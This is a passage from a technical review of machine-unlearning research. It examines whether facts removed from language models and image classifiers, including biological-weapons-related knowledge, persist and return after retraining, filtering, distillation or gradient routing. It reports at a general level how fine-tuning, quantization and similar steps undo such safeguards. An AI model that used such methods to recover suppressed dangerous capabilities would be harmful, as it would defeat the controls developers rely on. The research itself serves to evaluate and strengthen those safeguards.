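These results show that the methods resist this kind of retraining, but they don't establish that the facts have been removed. The held-out test relies on changes that many facts share, and MCU is designed to make its changes in directions that facts share less. That is close to the case Deeb and Roger warned about, in which retraining on some facts would not recover the others even if all of them survived. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor components hold the details specific to each item, so changing them may well destroy those details. But they leave for later work two kinds of test that might expose hidden knowledge, one using manipulative prompts and the other using lower numerical precision.

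*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar test of another method, JensUn, on facts from five topics. After retraining on two of the topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three at 200 steps and 9 at 1,000 steps. On one topic, it initially answered none of 20 questions correctly, and after training on ten of them it answered one of the other ten. The question sets are small, but recovery was far from the near-complete recovery of 2024. A version of NPO designed to resist retraining did worse in the same paper, and its score on the forgotten facts rose to 58 per cent after training on other material.

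Many unlearning methods still fail to stop models from regaining facts. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers unlearned facts from a Llama model with 3 billion weights until it answered none of the forget-set questions correctly. Retraining on a tenth of the set raised accuracy above 60 per cent in the worst case. The questions used for retraining could account for at most 10 percentage points of that accuracy.

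Unlearning can also damage a network in ways that a general knowledge score doesn't measure. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* tested how well image classifiers could learn a new task after unlearning. The researchers used eight methods to remove a fifth of the training data, froze the resulting networks, and trained a new final layer on each to recognise flowers. A network retrained without the data reached 90.3 per cent accuracy, and the original network reached 89.7 per cent. After unlearning with random labels, accuracy was 75.5 per cent. Some methods that score well on the usual tests immediately after unlearning also lost accuracy. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its method, update-matched unlearning, to existing methods for language models lowered recovery of the forgotten material and improved learning of a new task.

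### Forgetting that relearning cannot reverse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it overall. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) classifies forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that the abilities the model was meant to keep collapse too. The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

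In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive removal requests. They then briefly retrained the model on everything it had unlearned. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | After unlearning (forget / retain) | After relearning (forget / retain) | Internal shift before relearning |
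|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2 |

All three models had low accuracy after unlearning, but their activations had shifted by different amounts, as the last column shows. For each layer, Xu and colleagues took the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most, measured how far the activations had moved in that plane, and averaged the distance over the layers. Accuracy recovered fully where the shift was about 10 and almost not at all where it was 133. They also compared the overall pattern of activations before and after unlearning, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. After a single removal request, the similarity stayed close to 1 even though accuracy on the forget set had fallen. The results were broadly similar in other models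 with 3 to 14 billion weights.

One proposed explanation for why language models regain unlearned facts is that a small change to the weights can disrupt the final choice of words while leaving the internal representations usable. Large changes in many layers compound one another, and brief retraining cannot repair them.

Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the material survived, because most of the relearning used that same set. In the two recoverable cases, accuracy even finished above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but the gain may simply have come from training and testing the model on the same text. Accuracy on the retain set is more informative, since it returned from 14.4 to 65.2 per cent without any practice on that set. The model had evidently kept its general ability to predict such text, though this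 doesn't show whether it had kept the particular passages.

A common privacy measure was misleading in the ruined model. It estimates how easily someone could tell the forget set from the retain set by the probabilities the model gives them. After relearning, the model could predict almost none of the forgotten text, but its score on this measure looked like a full recovery. The score had fallen from 70.8 to 26.1 after unlearning, and relearning raised it to 74.5.

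Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without catastrophe. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set had dropped from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9. Accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, from 65.5 to 55.9 per cent, and recovered only to 58.3. The test was fairly weak, because the retraining used none of the forget set, whereas a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

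### Recovery from harmless text

Forgotten material sometimes returns after training on text that does not contain it. In one case, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage. *Erase or Hide?* reports that training on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers restored some forgotten knowledge in most of the unlearned models it tested.

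Results on the BLUR benchmark suggested that models recover the most unlearned knowledge when they train on text about a similar topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Each model had trained on its whole dataset once, so the larger datasets gave more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about wizards. However, taking only the best of many fluctuating scores may hide some real differences.

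They then compared topic and sentence form directly. They used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that had learned all of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After the model had unlearned ten of these authors, they tested whether it could still give their full names when asked, for example, who was born in a certain city on a certain date. One group of retraining questions asked for other facts about the unlearned authors, such as their birthplaces. The other group asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for authors the model had not unlearned.

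They measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. By this measure, *cat* and *cot* have a similarity of 0.67. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions on the same authors.

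Retraining on questions similar in form to the test questions consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, however long it lasted, even though those questions contained the names. For example, one question was where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the test was to name the author born in Kuwait City. Retraining on questions about other authors' names restored some of the missing names within a few steps, although those questions contained no information about Al-Kuwaiti.

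According to Yoon and colleagues, practice on questions of a similar form undoes the suppression of the forgotten answers because it pushes the unlearned model's weights in nearly the same direction as practice on those answers would. In Stone and Jupp's simple networks, the same kind of sharing makes one item help another. Kodama and colleagues likewise found that practice on other clauses tended to move the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure.

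The two groups of questions differed in form, but a difference in what they asked for may also explain part of the result. The first group's questions included the author's name, so only the second group gave the model practice at supplying a name that was not in the question. However, Yoon and colleagues also paraphrased the forget-set questions into many different forms before unlearning them. This reduced later recovery, made forgetting faster and did less harm to other abilities, as one would expect if the original method had mostly suppressed a fixed form of sentence.

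This finding is hard to reconcile with the result for invented birthdays. The birthday questions all had the same form, and the model had learned the answers by fine-tuning, as it had for the TOFU authors. Yet after unlearning by gradient difference, retraining on some birthdays did not restore the rest. The experiments differed in the strength of unlearning and in the retraining material, since the questions about other authors covered facts the model still retained. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

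### Could related knowledge explain the recovery?

A model that has unlearned certain facts still retains almost all the related ones. Juan Carlos became king of Spain two days after the dictator Franco died, so a model that has lost the date of the accession can still infer the year if it retains the fact that Franco died in 1975. Unlearning might suppress answers that are dates, and retraining on other dates might lift that suppression. The model would then answer correctly without having stored the accession date.

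The held-out test rules out the retraining data as the source of the answer, but the model might still infer the answer from other things it knows. Deeb and Roger require facts that nobody could infer from the remaining training data, and real events can only approximately meet that requirement. In the example question about Juan Carlos, the wrong options were only two to four years away from the right one, so a rough sense of history would not be enough. Inference would have to account for most of the original model's correct answers to explain a recovery rate of 88 per cent. That seems unlikely for dates, but is more plausible for exam subjects, where general understanding often narrows down the options.

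Invented facts answer the objection better. A random birth year has no connection to anything else, and the score of 31.2 per cent shows how little a model can gain without having learned the year. The recovery of birthdays after RMU and the experiment with frozen layers both pass this test. The TOFU names are nearly as good, because although an author's birthplace may suggest part of a name, Yoon and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the whole name.

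Whether the objection matters also depends on the purpose of unlearning. It matters a great deal to someone asking whether a memory survived. But a developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous ability has failed whether the model remembers the answer or can work it out again.

In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues retrain the model on the forget set, the material it was made to unlearn. These experiments cannot rule out the possibility that the model is learning the facts anew, because a model that had never seen the material would also improve with the same training. Xu and colleagues do not test such a model for comparison.

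The restoration test that Jang and colleagues ran on 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers has a different weakness. They first identified a small group of features that mark a class. In the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, switching off 20 such features cut recognition of birds by at least 95 percentage points and changed recognition of other classes by less than one. After unlearning, they adjusted each feature as follows:

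restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature had a value of 0.5 in the original model and 0.2 after unlearning, the test would set it to 3.2, more than six times its original strength. A later layer that remained only faintly sensitive to the feature might respond to that value. The classifier retrained without birds also scored high, so a high score could come from general visual features rather than a surviving trace of the class. Methods that weaken particular weights usually scored lower. The method that resets whole layers scored zero, but this result is also ambiguous, because the reset layers may only have lost the ability to use the original model's features. Jang and colleagues do not report how much the restoration disturbed recognition of the other classes.

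In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) use a retrained network as the baseline instead. Their test needs no images of the forgotten class and no copy of the original model. They generate random points in the space of features that feeds a classifier's final layer, then classify them with that layer. The points it classifies most confidently serve as examples of the retained classes. The researchers relabel the points it classifies least confidently, which probably lie near the boundaries between classes, as the forgotten class. They retrain only the final layer on these artificial points, then test it on real images.

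If the classifier now recognises birds, its earlier layers must still separate birds from other things, because the retraining contained no information about what birds look like. But a network that had never seen birds might also separate them, using features it learned for other animals. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on a network retrained without the class, and counted only recovery above this baseline as stronger evidence of a surviving trace. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the baseline. For the rest, related features may be enough to explain the recovery.

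Evidence of such an excess also appears without further training. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made barely visible changes to images that classifiers had unlearned. For more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10, the unlearned classifier recognised the altered versions better than a retrained one did.

Researchers can retrain image classifiers for comparison because these models are small. The equivalent control for facts that a language model learned in its original training is a model trained from the start without those facts, and none of these tests of language models included one.

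## Models that never learned the material, or were rebuilt without it

A never-trained control for a language model is expensive to make, because researchers have to find the material among millions of documents, remove it, and train a new model from random weights on the rest. Several groups have done this with models of moderate size. Most wanted to test whether a model without dangerous knowledge would still lack it after further training, but their models also serve as never-trained controls.

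### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted some of these models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that people with dangerous expertise tend to know.

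The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a program searched all the training text for them. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the unwanted topics. The two stages together took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. They repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

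The multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a test that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probabilities it gives to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that test, and their general knowledge remained about as good as the unfiltered model's.

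For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which scrambles its activations on unwanted topics, much as RMU does. On the multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking at first suppressed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering had, but further training reversed the order. The researchers trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics, and report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards.

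They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the unwanted knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the better evidence of latent structure, because the articles did not teach the filtered models the missing facts, so the knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must already have been in their weights. However, the models had little of this knowledge to lose or regain, since the researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio.

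Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract, but not without it. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the abstracts, because they could still draw answers from a passage about biology. Circuit breaking also interfered with this ability, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and helpful text in the prompt.

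The researchers also tried to strengthen the filtered models by teaching them false biology. They had another language model rewrite the documents behind the list of key terms and add errors. Training on these documents often raised scores on the test instead of lowering them, perhaps because even false text about biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

Whole documents may be too coarse a unit to filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its training data contained only English documents. They removed individual tokens about medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model.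 When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the filtered one. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as resistant to further training as a leading unlearning method.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

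Instead of retraining from scratch on filtered data, a developer can try to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned the material, which takes less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves this way also relearns the material as a never-trained model would learn it.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. They trained a network with random weights to copy the control in the same way. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The network that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the control, while the formerly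 bilingual model learned it much faster. The results were similar for models that kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

Before the Korean training, the three networks gave almost the same outputs, so no test of their answers could have shown which had once learned Korean. This evidence is especially useful because Deeb and Roger's held-out test cannot cover skills such as Korean and multiplication.

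The experiment also suggested a way to make unlearning last:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model, which becomes the teacher. One such method trains it to give every possible next token the same probability whenever the text is Korean.
2. Set up a student, a network of the same design with random weights.
3. Run both on the original training text, and adjust the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's.

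In the third step, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of predicting the actual next word. Nobody has to sort the text, because a Korean sentence won't teach the student Korean if the teacher treats all its continuations as equally likely. The teacher's weights may still encode a great deal about Korean, but knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's predictions can't affect the student's training. This is probably also why Kodama and colleagues' small distilled logic network failed to regain its clause.

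After this procedure the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, a student also copies any unwanted ability its teacher retains. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, and only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems. For a teacher trained towards equal probabilities, the figures were 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent. The RMU teacher's students were less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's.

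Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training any new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it:

student's weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random weight

With α at 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1, it is a new random network. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the values the researchers used to compare their method with others. A weight of 0.5, mixed with a random value of 0.2, becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the weights. The student then learns from the teacher until it is at least 95 per cent as good at the tasks it should keep.

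With a larger α, the student relearned more slowly but took more computation to repair, presumably because less of the old pattern of weights was left to build on for both. At the strongest settings, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining, and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. The computation figure covers the repair but not the training of the original model, which a developer would already have done.

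The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google with about 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues used the WMDP questions and a mild α of 0.25. Relearning became slower in every test, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

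### How far the weights have moved

Randomly initialized students and heavily damaged ones both end up far from the original weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) examined whether this distance predicts how well a network resists relearning by comparing unlearned image classifiers with a network retrained from scratch without the forget set.

The researchers' main forget set held 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class in CIFAR-10. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture. The retrained network got a little under half of the unusual ones right, as did networks unlearned by several different methods. The researchers then trained all the networks for ten more passes through only the retained images. The retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures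 did not change, but that of several unlearned networks rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100.

This experiment included a network that never trained on the forgotten items, and it left those items out of retraining. Language-model studies seldom combine these two controls. The recovery can only have come from what remained in the unlearned networks. It was a little weaker when the researchers replaced the retained images with images the networks had never trained on. That fits Stone and Jupp's explanation that practice on old items pulls shared weights back towards their old values.

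Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new weights by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If only two weights change, one by 3 and the other by 4, the distance is 5. In general, relearning most easily undid the methods that left networks closest to their original weights. The researchers also tested blends of the old and new weights in different proportions. Blends of the original and retrained networks performed badly, but for several of the easily reversed methods, accuracy stayed high in every blend tested.

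To test whether distance caused resistance, the researchers designed methods to increase it. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network on the retained images. Another rewards the network during training for moving away from its old weights. Networks treated with either method resisted relearning much better than those treated with earlier methods. A third method made the blends perform badly without moving the weights very far, and it was less effective, so distance was the better predictor of the two.

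The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images, so some of the gain came with a loss of abilities the networks should have kept. Distance can't be the whole explanation either. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly what it did before. Noise and random restarts, by contrast, disturb what the weights compute.

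Small weight changes during unlearning may also explain why storing a language model's weights less precisely can bring back unlearned knowledge. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.4312 to 0.4318, rounding to two decimal places turns both values into 0.43 and cancels the change. Siddiqui and colleagues propose this explanation, and found no such recovery in their much smaller image classifiers.

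### Confining knowledge to a few weights

Moving all the weights is unnecessary if the unwanted knowledge sits in a few known ones. Ordinary training spreads it out, but in 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to steer it during training, which they called gradient routing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million weights that learned from English Wikipedia, where the unwanted subject was biology. In each block they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the other main part of the block. Three rules governed training:

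- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as something else runs through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the normal way.

Afterwards the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. In principle this ablates a concept, as Lo and colleagues tried to do, but here the researchers had decided in advance where most of the concept would be stored.

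The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

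It seems to work because the labelled text makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early on, so later Spanish text, labelled or not, mostly adjusts those weights. In the researchers' measurements, Spanish text pushed much harder on the reserved weights than English text did.

When the model was trained on Wikipedia, routing reduced its efficiency at learning general knowledge by about 5 per cent. Routing preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than a filter that removed those subjects along with biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by giving each of several subjects its own small module, which developers can switch on or off.

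Earlier work on routing used models with at most 5 billion weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with 8 and 32 billion, but with a different aim, which is to remove unwanted behaviours. It routes those behaviours into parts added to a finished model whose own weights stay fixed, so it does not test whether routing can confine what a model of that size learns in its original training.

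### How fast a never-trained model learns

Shilov and colleagues gave their Wikipedia models the same relearning test, so the amount of retraining each needed can be compared directly. They trained each model on half biology and half other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The savings scores below compare the number of training steps each model needed with the number needed by the strictly filtered model, which serves as the never-trained control.

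| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.86 |
| Never trained on biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 0.07 |
| Never trained on biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million | 0 |
| Biology confined to reserved weights, then deleted | 350 | 92 million | 0 |

Rebuilt student models are missing because Lee and colleagues compared theirs over a fixed number of steps and did not count the tokens needed to reach a common target.

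The full Wikipedia data held about 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the strictly filtered control needed two-thirds of that amount and the unlearned model needed a tenth. Knowledge of neighbouring subjects explains little of this difference, since the model trained on medicine and chemistry caught up only 25 steps sooner than the one that was not. The model with deleted weights was slightly worse than the filtered models on general subjects, which could have slowed its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training had been stopped early, at the same level of general performance, the difference in relearning disappeared in the later stages.

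In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, after removing the fifth of the text with the most medical content. They then trained these filtered models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. This first-time learning took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens, more than 600 times fewer than Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed.

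The choice of target probably explains much of this. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so a little training on journal articles may have lowered the filtered models' error by teaching them the style of such articles, without teaching them much medicine. Shilov and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested their models on the same kind of encyclopedia article throughout. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that brought each model to the target soonest. Whatever the reason, a model that regains its old score after 100,000 tokens may have retained none of the material.

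They also applied RMU to the already filtered models. Little medical knowledge remained for RMU to suppress, yet the models then needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as much PubMed text to reach the target. As in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, the suppression itself evidently slowed learning, so a savings score such as 0.86 may understate how much knowledge survived.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method makes relearning much harder. Every 50 steps during the original training on filtered text, they add one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. Their largest model needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens of retraining, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its predictions of general text were hardly worse than an unfiltered model's, though its answers to biology questions suffered more. With the filtered model as the control, its savings score is about −19, which reflects how hard the suppression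 is to reverse. By the end of the longest retraining, the suppressed models no longer had an advantage over Rathi and Radford's token filtering on medical questions.

An unlearned model's head start over a filtered one doesn't always come from memory of the removed facts. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed any document with two terms from a list that included "pathogen", so it must have removed a lot of ordinary biology too. An unlearned model still has that biology, which could account for some of its speed. Filter errors can instead make the gap between the models look too small. If some of the unwanted material gets through, as French did into GPT-2's training data, the filtered model learns faster than one that had never seen any of it.

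Researchers could separate these possibilities by retraining both unlearned and filtered models on some facts and testing them on others. If retraining restored the held-out facts in the unlearned model but not in the filtered one, knowledge of ordinary biology and practice with the questions would be unlikely explanations. Siddiqui and colleagues did the equivalent with image classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers can now run the comparison on language models without paying for the original training.
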